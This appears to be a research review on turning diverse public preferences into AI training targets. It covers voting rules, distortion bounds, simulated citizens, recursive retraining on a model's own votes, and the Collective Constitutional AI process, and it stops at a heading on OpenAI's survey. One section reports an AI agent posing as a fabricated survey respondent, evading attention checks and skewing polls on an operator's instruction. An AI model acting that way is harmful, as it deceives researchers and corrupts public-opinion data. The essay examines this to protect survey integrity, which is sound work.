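The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 when it makes sense to add utilities. Suppose each citizen and the group as a whole choose consistently between gambles, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every citizen is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities. This is a strong argument for something like mean utility, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying one citizen's utilities by 10 changes none of that citizen's choices, but it makes the citizen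 count ten times as much in the sum.

In the example, A wins if a point on the sixty's scale counts for more than 5.3 times as much as a point on the forty's. Stretching everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1 multiplies the sixty's gap by 10 and the forty's by 1.25. That is a ratio of 8, which is above 5.3, so the result reverses and A wins. Whether to rescale is a moral choice, because rescaling gives all citizens an equal range but also treats a mild preference as if it were a strong one.

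Real people can also exaggerate. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. The rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median would stay at 6, so a developer who fears exaggeration can use medians. Synthetic citizens have no stake in the result, which is an advantage of simulation, although whoever writes their personas might have one.

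### What a vote share leaves out

Changing how strongly the forty feel can change the best outcome without changing any votes. If they valued A at 0.4 and B at 0.5, the vote share would still be 0.60, but A would now have the higher mean utility, 0.49 to B's 0.47. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell which of the two cases is the real one.

In a hypothetical example from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices between answers. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their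 average utility across people from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much mean utility a method can lose. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable mean utility to the mean utility the method achieves. In the example, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.63 / 0.37, or about 1.7.

They assume that people answer with some randomness. A citizen with utilities u(A) and u(B) picks A with probability

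1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

where β measures how reliably answers follow utilities. This is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it closely resembles the Thurstonian one. The randomness is useful, because a citizen who barely prefers A will often vote for B. With β = 5, the sixty pick A only 62% of the time, while the forty pick B 98% of the time. A's vote share falls to 38%, so the vote now agrees with mean utility. With β = 20, the sixty pick A 88% of the time, and A wins again with 53%.

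Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when given a persona, often gives the same answer every time, like a citizen with a very high β. Its votes then contain almost no information about strength of feeling, however many the developer collects.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person answers one question, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. In the worst case, a small minority values one outcome at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority mildly likes everything except that outcome. If the groups are the right sizes, every vote share is exactly 50%, and no rule can identify the outcome with the highest mean utility.

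These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower for a real public. The calculation also depends on utilities between 0 and 1 being comparable across people, so a developer who rejects that comparison has no reason to care about distortion.

Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one could help a great deal. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent public from one split between two passionate camps. They cite work showing that two comparisons per person can, under mild conditions, reveal the mix of opinions well enough to apply any rule based on utilities. Developers can easily ask synthetic citizens a second question, but the method depends on how each person's answers relate to each other, and synthetic publics reproduce those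 relationships badly.

### More than two outcomes

Suppose we add an outcome C, which is the same rise in interest rates a month later, and all 100 citizens slightly prefer B to C. The sixty then rank the outcomes A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

| | Vote share against A | Vote share against B | Vote share against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |
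| C | 0.40 | 0.00 | – | 0.20 |

A beats both other outcomes in a majority vote, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone ranks it above its near-copy.

Ordinary preference training implicitly uses Borda counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a developer fits one utility per outcome to comparisons from a mixed public, the utilities rank the outcomes by Borda count. The proof assumes that every pair is compared equally often and that the model can give any outcome any utility. The loss that trained the simulated assembly's student has the same form as the one in the proof. In this example, a student with one utility per outcome would choose B over A 58% of the time, although only 40% of citizens do. A student that learned each pair separately could match the 40%, but no single set of utilities would then describe its answers.

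In terms of utilities, a Borda count replaces each citizen's utility for an outcome with the outcome's position in that citizen's ranking, then averages the positions. Very strong likes and dislikes therefore usually count for less than they would in mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this hurts the students who need the grant, but that giving extra influence to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

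A long list of outcomes is likely to contain near-copies, so the number of versions of a policy that the developer includes can change its rank. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to outcomes with many close neighbours, but it works only as well as the developer's measure of closeness. Taking a majority label for each pair before fitting also avoids the problem in this example. The fitted utilities then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks outcomes by how many majority contests they win, so A comes first with two wins, B second with one and C last with none.

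#### Arrow's theorem and majority cycles

Majority labels have a different weakness, which is that they can form a cycle. Suppose C is instead a cut in public spending, and the sixty disagree about it, with thirty ranking the outcomes A, B, C and thirty ranking them C, A, B. The forty rank them B, C, A. Then 60% of the citizens prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A.

Every citizen has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No single utility function can reproduce them, since A's utility would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. Under the Copeland rule, all three outcomes tie. A student model trained on the vote shares, with one utility per outcome, would rank B first, C second, and A third. It would pick A over B 43% of the time, while 60% of citizens prefer A to B.

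Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more outcomes, no rule for combining citizens' rankings can meet a few basic conditions unless it always copies the same citizen's ranking. As Conitzer and colleagues explain the theorem, the rule must accept any set of individual rankings and return a complete, consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must place A above B. The group's ranking of A and B must also depend only on how citizens rank those two.

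Most people who study voting give up the last requirement. The Borda count violates it, so adding a later rate rise as an option could change the order of the tax and the original rate rise. The theorem doesn't apply to mean utility, which uses more than rankings, but using mean utility requires assuming that utilities are comparable between citizens.

When majority preferences form a cycle, reasonable voting rules can each rank a different outcome first. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three outcomes, the Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which removes the outcome with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, puts B first. A developer can at least count the cycles before training, if enough citizens judged each pair for the majorities to be reliable.

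Another solution is to choose at random using a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities that no other choice beats in an average majority contest. In the cycle of 100 citizens, it picks A and B with probability 40% each and C with probability 20%. When one outcome beats all the others, the lottery always picks that outcome. A method called Nash learning trains a model toward this lottery directly, without fitting utilities first. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, while the worst-case distortion of standard training can be about twice as high when β is large. But a lottery picks one outcome from a list without ranking the rest, so it can't replace a target utility in a method that needs a label for every pair.

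#### When even unanimity fails

The results so far assume that the model can give each outcome any utility. Real models calculate all their answers from shared weights, so changing one utility also changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version in which each outcome has a fixed list of features and its utility is a weighted sum of them. It proves that training with any of a broad class of losses, including the standard one, can produce a model that ranks B above A even if every citizen prefers A, because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons can get this one wrong.

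The same training can also miss the majority's ranking even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle and the model could represent that ranking perfectly. Training on majority labels can fix this, but Ge and colleagues prove that in their setting any rule that uses only majority labels must sometimes contradict a preference that everyone shares. They designed another rule that avoids both failures. The algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reduces both kinds of failure on synthetic and real data, compared with the standard method.

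These proofs show that failures are possible but don't establish that they are common. A developer can easily check for them by listing the pairs on which nearly every citizen agreed and testing whether the trained student ranks them the same way.

### Changing the rule among simulated voters

In a position paper, Conitzer and colleagues propose making the aggregation rule an explicit part of training. The developer would first train a model to predict individual people's ratings from their characteristics, then simulate ratings for a representative sample and combine them with a chosen rule. The developer could try a different rule without collecting new data. This is close to a simulated assembly, except that the simulator learns from real people's judgments.

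*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) did vary the voting method. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents simulated communities in Chicago and Houston voting on 27 transit policies. Each policy set the bus fare, the sales tax and a fee for drivers, each at a low, medium or high level. The agents either approved exactly five policies, approved any number, or ranked up to five. A conventional transport model also scored every policy by travellers' total utility, which corresponds to mean utility, and by the worst-off traveller's utility, which corresponds to maximin.

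The top policies were stable across the three voting methods and broadly similar to the transport model's recommendations, although the agents were less favorable to taxes. This stability is weak evidence that the voting method hardly matters, because the study's design made agreement among the methods likely. Each agent spoke for a whole community, so disagreements within communities disappeared before the vote. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all random variation. When voters largely agree, every sensible voting method picks the same winner. Synthetic citizens generally vary less than real people, so tests on them will tend to understate how much the method matters when real people vote.

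### How simulation errors affect each rule

A simulator error can badly distort one kind of target and leave another unchanged. Suppose 55% of the public prefers A, and the simulator reports 95%. The majority label stays the same, but a student trained on the vote share learns to pick A 95% of the time. In a Thurstonian model with the same σ values, the gap between the two utilities becomes 13 times as large. If the true share is 48% and the simulator reports 52%, the majority label is reversed, but the vote-share target moves by only four points.

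Synthetic publics often exaggerate majorities. This error doesn't change a majority label, because exaggerating a majority doesn't change which side holds it. But the label also discards the majority's size, turning 55% into 100%, which is a larger exaggeration than the simulator's. A developer who wants the student to reflect how divided the public is should use vote shares and correct them with a real survey. Majority labels make sense for a developer who only cares about which side has more support, provided they leave out pairs close to 50% or check them with real people.

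Majority labels also work badly with small panels. If 60% of a simulated population prefers A, the vote share for A in panels of six still averages 0.60. The majority label, with ties counted as half, averages 0.68, which is higher than the population's share but lower than the average close to 1 that large panels would give.

The remaining rules have weaknesses of their own:

| Rule | An error that changes the result |
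|---|---|
| Mean utility | The simulator exaggerates the sixty's gap from 0.1 to more than 0.53, and A replaces B |
| Borda count | With the later rate rise on the list, the simulator reports 70% for B over C instead of 100%, and A replaces B |
| Maximin | The simulator gives one citizen in 100 a utility of 0.05 for B, and A replaces B |

Random errors on separate pairs partly cancel in a Borda count, because each outcome's score is an average over the whole list. But a mistake about B and C can change the order of A and B, so the developer has to check more than the pairs that matter most. Mean utility depends on strength of feeling, which developers can't check against a survey that only records votes. Maximin is the hardest to use with simulated citizens, because it judges each outcome by its least satisfied citizen. In a large synthetic public, some persona will almost certainly be wrong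 about any given outcome, and that persona may decide the result. Averaging the utilities of the least satisfied tenth would be less sensitive to such errors.

### Weights for parties, countries and minorities

All these rules can count some citizens more than others. The weighted vote share is

Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is citizen i's weight and vᵢ is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. If the sixty live in one country and the forty in another, counting people equally gives 0.60. Counting the two countries equally gives 0.50. If the second country actually has nine times the population of the first, weighting by population gives 0.10. No survey can show which of these is right, because they answer different questions about who should count.

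A developer also sets weights by choosing which personas to create. The simulated assembly gave each party half the votes and independents none, regardless of each group's share of the electorate. Conitzer and colleagues note that elections normally rule out weighted votes by requiring anonymity, meaning that swapping two voters' ballots can't change the result. They leave open whether AI training should also require anonymity, since a developer might want to give experienced evaluators more weight.

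The statistical weights that Wang and colleagues fitted to survey results make a simulation more accurate, but they don't indicate whose views deserve more influence. If a developer also uses weights to give some groups more influence, it should report the two kinds separately. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a group has a large weight because the simulator represented it poorly or because someone decided it should have more say.

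Giving a minority extra weight also magnifies the simulator's errors about that group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the public and the simulator's estimate of its support for option A is wrong by 20 percentage points. With ordinary weights, this makes the estimate of total support wrong by two points. If the developer gives the group half the total weight to protect its interests, the error grows to ten points. Simulations may be least accurate for minorities, so developers may most need real respondents from the groups they most want to protect.

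A minority veto requires a different rule. For example, the developer could use a label only if at least 40% of every group accepts it. In the running example, none of the forty prefers the tax and none of the sixty prefers the rate rise, so neither outcome would qualify. The developer would then have to leave the pair out of training. This favours the status quo, because the student would keep whatever preference it had before, even though nobody chose it.

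### Keeping several targets

A developer can also keep the groups' preferences separate. If one model serves the sixty and another serves the forty, each according to its group's preferences, mean utility rises to 0.69, higher than applying either A or B to everyone could achieve.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this for groups that overlap. A young rural woman belongs to several groups but can receive only one answer, so training a separate model for each group doesn't work. Their method trains a single model that adjusts its answers to the user's groups and does nearly as well for every group as theory allows. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure the results. For the worst-served group, the best single choice was on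 average 1.08 times as good as what their method provided and 1.28 times as good as what ordinary Nash learning provided. The method also helped every group in a test with ratings generated by a language model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a single model that estimates a range of utilities for each outcome, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tested this on training data in which some raters had judged replies on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. In cases where the user had tried to trick a chatbot, a standard model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. A model that estimated ranges and scored each reply by the low end of its range did so in 13.4% of these cases, and was nearly as good at recognising helpful replies. Applied to citizens' votes, this scoring method would favour outcomes that few people strongly dislike, making it a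 milder form of maximin.

Separate targets work for coffee and advice, where each user can receive something different, but a country can't have a carbon tax only for the citizens who want one. If an AI system acts on matters that affect everyone, someone still has to decide which group's preferences it follows. Conitzer and colleagues add that several AI systems with different goals may conflict, and suggest that it might be best not to create them.

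## What happens when a model simulates the public that will retrain it?

A developer who retrains a model every few months needs new votes each time, and the most convenient simulator of the public is the last model it trained. This can become circular in four ways. The simulator's own leanings can affect the votes. The developer can evaluate the new model against the same simulation used to train it. If the simulator and the new model come from the same family, they can make the same mistakes. Each later simulator can also inherit what earlier ones taught. Repeated training doesn't usually amplify a model's leanings, although one common method does. But a mistake about the public can persist through any number of rounds, and the developer can detect it only by using real people's answers.

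### The simulator's own leanings

Language models lean politically even when they aren't given a persona. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, scored popular models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches German voters with parties. The models leaned towards left-wing parties, larger models more strongly, and the language of the questions affected the results. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, had nine models write 56,700 news articles from the descriptions of 2,100 real ones. Unlike base models, the instruction-tuned models had a consistent political bias.

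A leaning matters here only if it affects the votes of citizens who don't share it. As an illustration, suppose the simulated share for a carbon tax is

(1 − w)(h + b) + wm

where h is the real share of the public that prefers the tax, b is the simulator's error about the public, and m is how often the model picks the tax when it answers for itself. The weight w, which is below 1, is the extent to which the model's own leaning leaks into its citizens' votes. If h is 60%, b is −10 points, m is 90% and w is 0.3, the simulated share is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 90% = 62%. That is nearly right, but only because the two errors cancel.

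One reply is that predicting an opinion doesn't require holding it. A pollster can forecast a win for a party she detests, and a model may describe a public it disagrees with. In the formula, w would then be 0. Models sometimes come close to this. Nearly all the detailed Korean citizens that GPT-6-sol simulated preferred climate adaptation, which the model almost never chose without a persona. The simulated citizens may have misrepresented real Koreans, but the model clearly wasn't just repeating its own view.

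The reply doesn't hold for every model. In the debates that Taubenfeld and colleagues ran, fine-tuning the model on a Republican's answers shifted even the views of the Democrat it simulated, so changing the model's own views changed how it portrayed other people.

A developer can estimate w with a similar experiment by fine-tuning two copies of the simulator in opposite directions and having both play the same citizens. Suppose that when answering for themselves, one copy picks the tax 90% of the time and the other 30%, while their simulated publics pick it 62% and 44% of the time, respectively. Dividing the 18-point difference between the publics by the 60-point difference between the copies gives a w of 0.3. This assumes the fine-tuning didn't also change b.

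The bias b remains even when w is 0. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which models answered as members of various social groups, and the answers were closer to what outsiders expect members to say than to what members actually say. A model can make that mistake about a group even if it has no view of its own on the question.

### Scoring the student against the simulation

In the example, a student that learns to pick the tax 62% of the time matches its target perfectly, whether real support is 60% or 30%. The 90.6% that Mazeika and colleagues reported also measures only the match to a target, so it doesn't show whether that target reflects real support.

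The usual defence is to check the simulator against people on some questions and then trust it on similar ones. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate". One of their two conditions for relying on it is that the model must not have seen the test questions, or others of the kind it will face, during training. Researchers rarely check this. In a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, only one tested the models on new scenarios.

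The second condition is that the simulator's errors must be unrelated to what the developer wants to measure. Suppose a simulator overstates support for the tax by five points among Democrats and understates it by five among Republicans. With equal numbers of each, total support is right, but the gap between the parties is off by ten points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

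Good average results can also hide poor accuracy on particular topics. In one large comparison, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. A developer who validated a simulator on consumer preferences would learn little about how accurately it predicts people's views on whose lives to save first.

Asking synthetic citizens to explain their votes isn't an independent check, because a model's stated reasons can leave out things that affected its answer. Retraining adds another problem, because once a developer has trained on a survey, the next simulator may do well on it from memory. The developer therefore has to keep some real answers out of all training and use them only for scoring.

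### Related models

Mazeika and colleagues used a large Llama model to train a small one. Models from the same family tend to share training text and methods, so a small model probably hasn't learned much about bus drivers that contradicts the large one. If both underestimate support for the tax, their agreement can be mistaken for evidence that the estimate is right.

Related models can also pass on traits that the training data doesn't mention. Cloud and colleagues (2025), cited in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), showed that beliefs can transfer this way, but didn't see the effect between models with different bases. The two Llamas have different bases, so hidden transfer is probably not the main concern there. It is a greater concern when a model's own votes retrain a copy of that model.

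Choosing an unrelated simulator removes that risk, but unrelated models can still make the same mistake. The six models in the Shin-Kori replay came from four developers and all ended on the wrong side, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini erred in opposite directions on Europeans' trust in other people, so comparing those two would reveal a problem.

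### When the student becomes the next simulator

Suppose the student that learned the 62% share then simulates the public for the next round. Its own leaning, m, is now 62% instead of 90%. If b and w stay the same, the new simulated share is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 62% = 53.6%. Each round removes 70% of what remains of the original leaning, so the share settles at h + b, or 50%, which still includes the error b. This is further from the truth than the first round's share, which was only two points off, but a developer who saw the figures converge could easily mistake that for success.

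In a second illustration, the simulator starts with the right share, but each round squares the odds. This would happen if the developer drew two votes at a time and kept only matching pairs, perhaps to filter out careless answers. With 60% support for the tax, 36% of pairs are both for the tax and 16% are both for the rate rise, so the tax's share of the remaining votes is 36/52, or 69%. Halving the simulator's temperature has the same effect on the odds.

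| Round | First illustration | Second illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% (model's own leaning) | 60% |
| 1 | 62% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 84% |
| 3 | 51% | 96% |
| Eventually | 50% | 100% |

In the second illustration, the public's mild preference becomes near-unanimity in three rounds, and the 40% who disagreed become 4%.

Chance alone can have a similar effect, but more slowly. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies a model that repeatedly re-estimates the share p of yes votes from its own samples. If each generation draws n votes and adopts the share in that sample, the variance p(1 − p) shrinks on average by a fraction 1/n per round. The variance halves in about 69 rounds with 100 votes, and in about four rounds with panels of six. Eventually one answer disappears. A student that learns a single ranking from thousands of questions should drift much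 more slowly.

#### What happened in experiments

Nobody seems to have run a simulated assembly for several rounds, with the model trained on each round's results simulating the next. Researchers have instead retrained models on news articles, tweets and advice that the models generated, and two of these experiments measured political lean.

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model, on 1,518 news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of the articles GPT-2 generated leaned right. Training on the human articles raised this to 53.7%, and six rounds of training on its own articles raised it to 67.6%, after which it levelled off. They measured lean with a classifier trained on human ratings of news outlets, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment of itself. But they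 always took GPT-2's most likely continuation, which exaggerates whatever is already common, much as in the second illustration.

The second experiment had less one-sided results. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, used tweets by US senators and tried five mixtures of left-wing and right-wing posts over 20 generations. Mixtures that began far to the left or right became more neutral. Mildly left-wing ones moved further left, and mildly right-wing ones crossed over to the left. This would fit the first illustration, with every chain moving towards one resting point somewhat left of centre. But the models had only 1 to 2 billion weights. Llama-3.3-70B also rated the tweets, so the location of the centre depends on its ratings.

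Roe and colleagues tested seven traits, including superstitious optimism, cynicism about human nature and a belief that NVIDIA's shares would fall. They gave a model one of the traits, then trained on its output for several rounds. With supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy examples, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In 270 runs on model-written documents, a trait grew in only 12. Growth was also sensitive to small changes. In one setup, a trait grew when training started with 24 examples but nearly disappeared when it started with 26. Models whose traits grew often became incoherent, and one replied almost entirely in emojis.

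Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's replies as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. The traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous round's weights, but mostly stopped growing when each round started again from the original weights.

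Training on vote shares probably resembles the safer method, because the loss is lowest when the student copies the split exactly. Having the latest model judge its own answers, then training on the ones it prefers, is closer to the risky method. But the comparison is loose, because general cheerfulness is very different from a preference between a carbon tax and a rate rise.

Cycles in the public's preferences create a further problem. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that when majority preferences form a cycle, training that always stays close to the latest model never settles. The model's preferences keep cycling, so the target would depend on when the developer stopped training.

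### AI answers in real surveys

Surveying real people avoids retraining a model on its own simulation of the public, provided that people write the answers. Westwood (2025) showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that an AI agent can complete online surveys as a made-up person. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, and an operator could instruct it to shift a poll's result. Westwood also cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of respondents on Prolific reported using AI for open-ended questions, but he acknowledges that nobody has precisely measured how common AI fraud is.

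Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood treated three different things as one: people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey when given a link, and agents that maintain an account on a managed panel unaided. They argue that he demonstrated the second, and that the third is much harder because panel companies track respondents over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another has advised it.

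A Prolific-funded study supports their view. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, but those answers were poor and looked more like the work of old scripted bots than of chatbots. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake and that outside researchers can't test its detector. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that some apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who knew little English and filled out surveys for money.

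The amount of contamination determines how much a developer should worry. If 60% of real people prefer the tax and AI respondents choose it 90% of the time, the measured share is 60.3% when AI respondents make up 1% of the sample and 64.8% when they make up 16%. A developer can probably tolerate the first error but not the second, particularly if it uses the survey to correct a simulator biased in the same direction.

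#### People whose views come from models

Real respondents can also bring a model's opinions into a survey by consulting the model. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that this can shape the substance of an answer as well as its wording. The data then look human but contain the model's distortions. People have less reason to consult a model for a quick choice between A and B than for an essay question.

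Over a longer period, people's preferences may drift towards the existing tendencies of the models they use (Qiu and colleagues, 2025, cited by Roe and colleagues). This would create a slower loop, in which the model influences the public, the public answers the survey, and the model is retrained on those answers. There is little direct evidence for the whole loop, but the first illustration suggests why it could matter.

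Suppose that between rounds the public moves 5% of the way towards the model's answers, while the simulator's error stays at −10 points and w at 0.3. After the first few rounds, the model's support for the tax stays about nine points below the public's. The public's support then keeps falling by about half a point per round, because the simulator's estimate is always ten points below the public's current support. An accurate survey would record the fall but not its cause. To investigate the cause, the developer could compare people who use models heavily with people who rarely do, although the two groups will differ in other ways.

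### Which remedies work?

Using a separate simulator that never trains on its own votes would stop the inheritance. In the first illustration, every round would give 62% instead of drifting to 50%. But the separate model's own leanings and errors would stay in the target. Kovač and colleagues tried something similar by picking a new base model at random from four families in each generation. The political lean of the tweets still shifted, perhaps because the generated posts carried that lean from one family to the next.

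A base model might make a better simulator, since it samples more faithfully than an instruction-tuned one, but every base model that Jang and colleagues compared still failed two of their five tests. As they gradually moved a base model's weights towards those of its instruction-tuned version, its errors increased. A developer could therefore look for an intermediate version that follows the voting instructions without giving the same answer every time. Nobody seems to have tested such a model, or an ordinary base model, as the simulator in a repeated assembly.

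Asking for a distribution instead of individual votes should reduce the problem in the second illustration, since the developer no longer has to sample from a model that repeats its most likely answer. It may also lower w, because the question is explicitly about other people, but it doesn't remove b. Jang and colleagues showed that describing reduces the error in a single round, but they didn't retrain a model on its own descriptions, so we don't know whether the descriptions would stay accurate.

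Adding fresh human data is the way to prevent collapse that has the most evidence behind it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work showing that new real data in each round can prevent collapse, and finds that biased estimates speed up collapse. In experiments by Kovač and colleagues on ordinary tweets, quality and diversity hardly fell over 20 generations when one in 16 of the added posts was synthetic. They fell further at one in eight and one in four, and at one in two they fell about as far as they would at any higher share. But a developer who can collect 15 real votes for every simulated one has little need for the simulation.

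Smaller amounts of human data would help less. The true figure in both illustrations is 60%. If half of every label came from an accurate survey, the first would settle at 56% instead of 50%, and the second at 75% instead of 100%. Raising the survey's share to three quarters would bring the second down to 64%. Using the human answers to estimate the simulator's error and subtract it, as statistical correction does, is more efficient than mixing them into the labels.

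Starting each student from the original weights takes little effort, and Roe and colleagues tested this remedy more directly than any other. It prevents a preference from building up in the weights, but the votes can still carry an error from one round to the next. A developer could check for this by using the control from an earlier study. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) retrains one model on its own output and another on human data only. GPT-2 shifted politically to the right after a single round of training on balanced human articles, so without this control the developer could blame the simulated votes for a change that any retraining would have caused.

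## What has asking real people about model values produced?

Anthropic has trained an experimental model on principles that members of the public wrote and voted for. OpenAI surveyed people in 19 countries and reworded part of its rules for model behaviour. Meta published more than 230,000 human choices between chatbot replies. None of these projects asked people to choose between outcomes such as a carbon tax and a rise in interest rates, so none supplies a target utility directly. But they show how much material real people can provide and how much the organisers shape it.

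### Voting on a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults took part. A survey company recruited them to match the population on age, gender, income and geography.

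Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The organisers provided 21 example statements to start. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept 275 statements after moderation.

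Participants could respond to one another's statements only by voting, so nobody had to explain or defend a view. This made the exercise more like a poll than a citizens' assembly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* nevertheless describes Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model on written principles, as a promising starting point for an "Alignment Assembly".

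To choose among the 275 statements, the organisers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis compares people's voting records and sorts those who vote alike into opinion groups. The score for a statement s is the product, over all groups g, of the estimated probability that a member of the group agrees with it:

GAC(s) = Πg P(agree | g, s)

The participants fell into two groups, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, but the paper reports 1,002 participants elsewhere.) If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, its overall support would be 79%, but its score would be 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475, which is below the cut-off of 0.723. Because neither group's agreement rate can exceed 1, a statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it.

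*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose govern everyone. This is partly right. The score protects the smaller group from the larger one, but not a minority whose members are spread across both. If a tenth of each group strongly opposes a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes easily.

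The organisers set the cut-off to match Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

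About half of the ideas in the public's version also appear in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version puts more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often describes what the model should do than what it should avoid. Participants disagreed with each other less than you might expect. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. That gap may reflect the choice of statements as much as public consensus, since few people would vote against a statement that a chatbot should be respectful.

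### The model trained on it

In Constitutional AI, a language model compares two replies and chooses the one that better fits a written principle. Those choices become training labels, while human ratings still teach the model to be helpful. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same, including the random seeds. This comparison was much better controlled than the one in the simulated assembly.

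The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On a second rating, the standard model scored 22 Elo points higher, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was barely statistically significant. The paper calls the rating "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it's unclear which model raters judged safer.

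The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a benchmark for social stereotypes, which tests whether a model falls back on a stereotype when the given facts can't answer a question. The improvement was comparatively large on disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. But each constitution had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

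For a developer looking for a target utility, the most interesting result is that the public model, whose principles came from a representative sample of Americans, answered political survey questions less like Americans than the standard model did. Its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, it was doing roughly what participants had asked for.

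In other respects the model became more willing to answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused. A constitution that favours objectivity could plausibly produce both changes.

None of these tests measures whether the model follows the public constitution. Huang and colleagues say they have no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) still described adherence to specific principles as not yet investigated. The simulated assembly work did measure the model's match to its target, but no real person contributed to that target.

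### OpenAI's survey and its Model Spec

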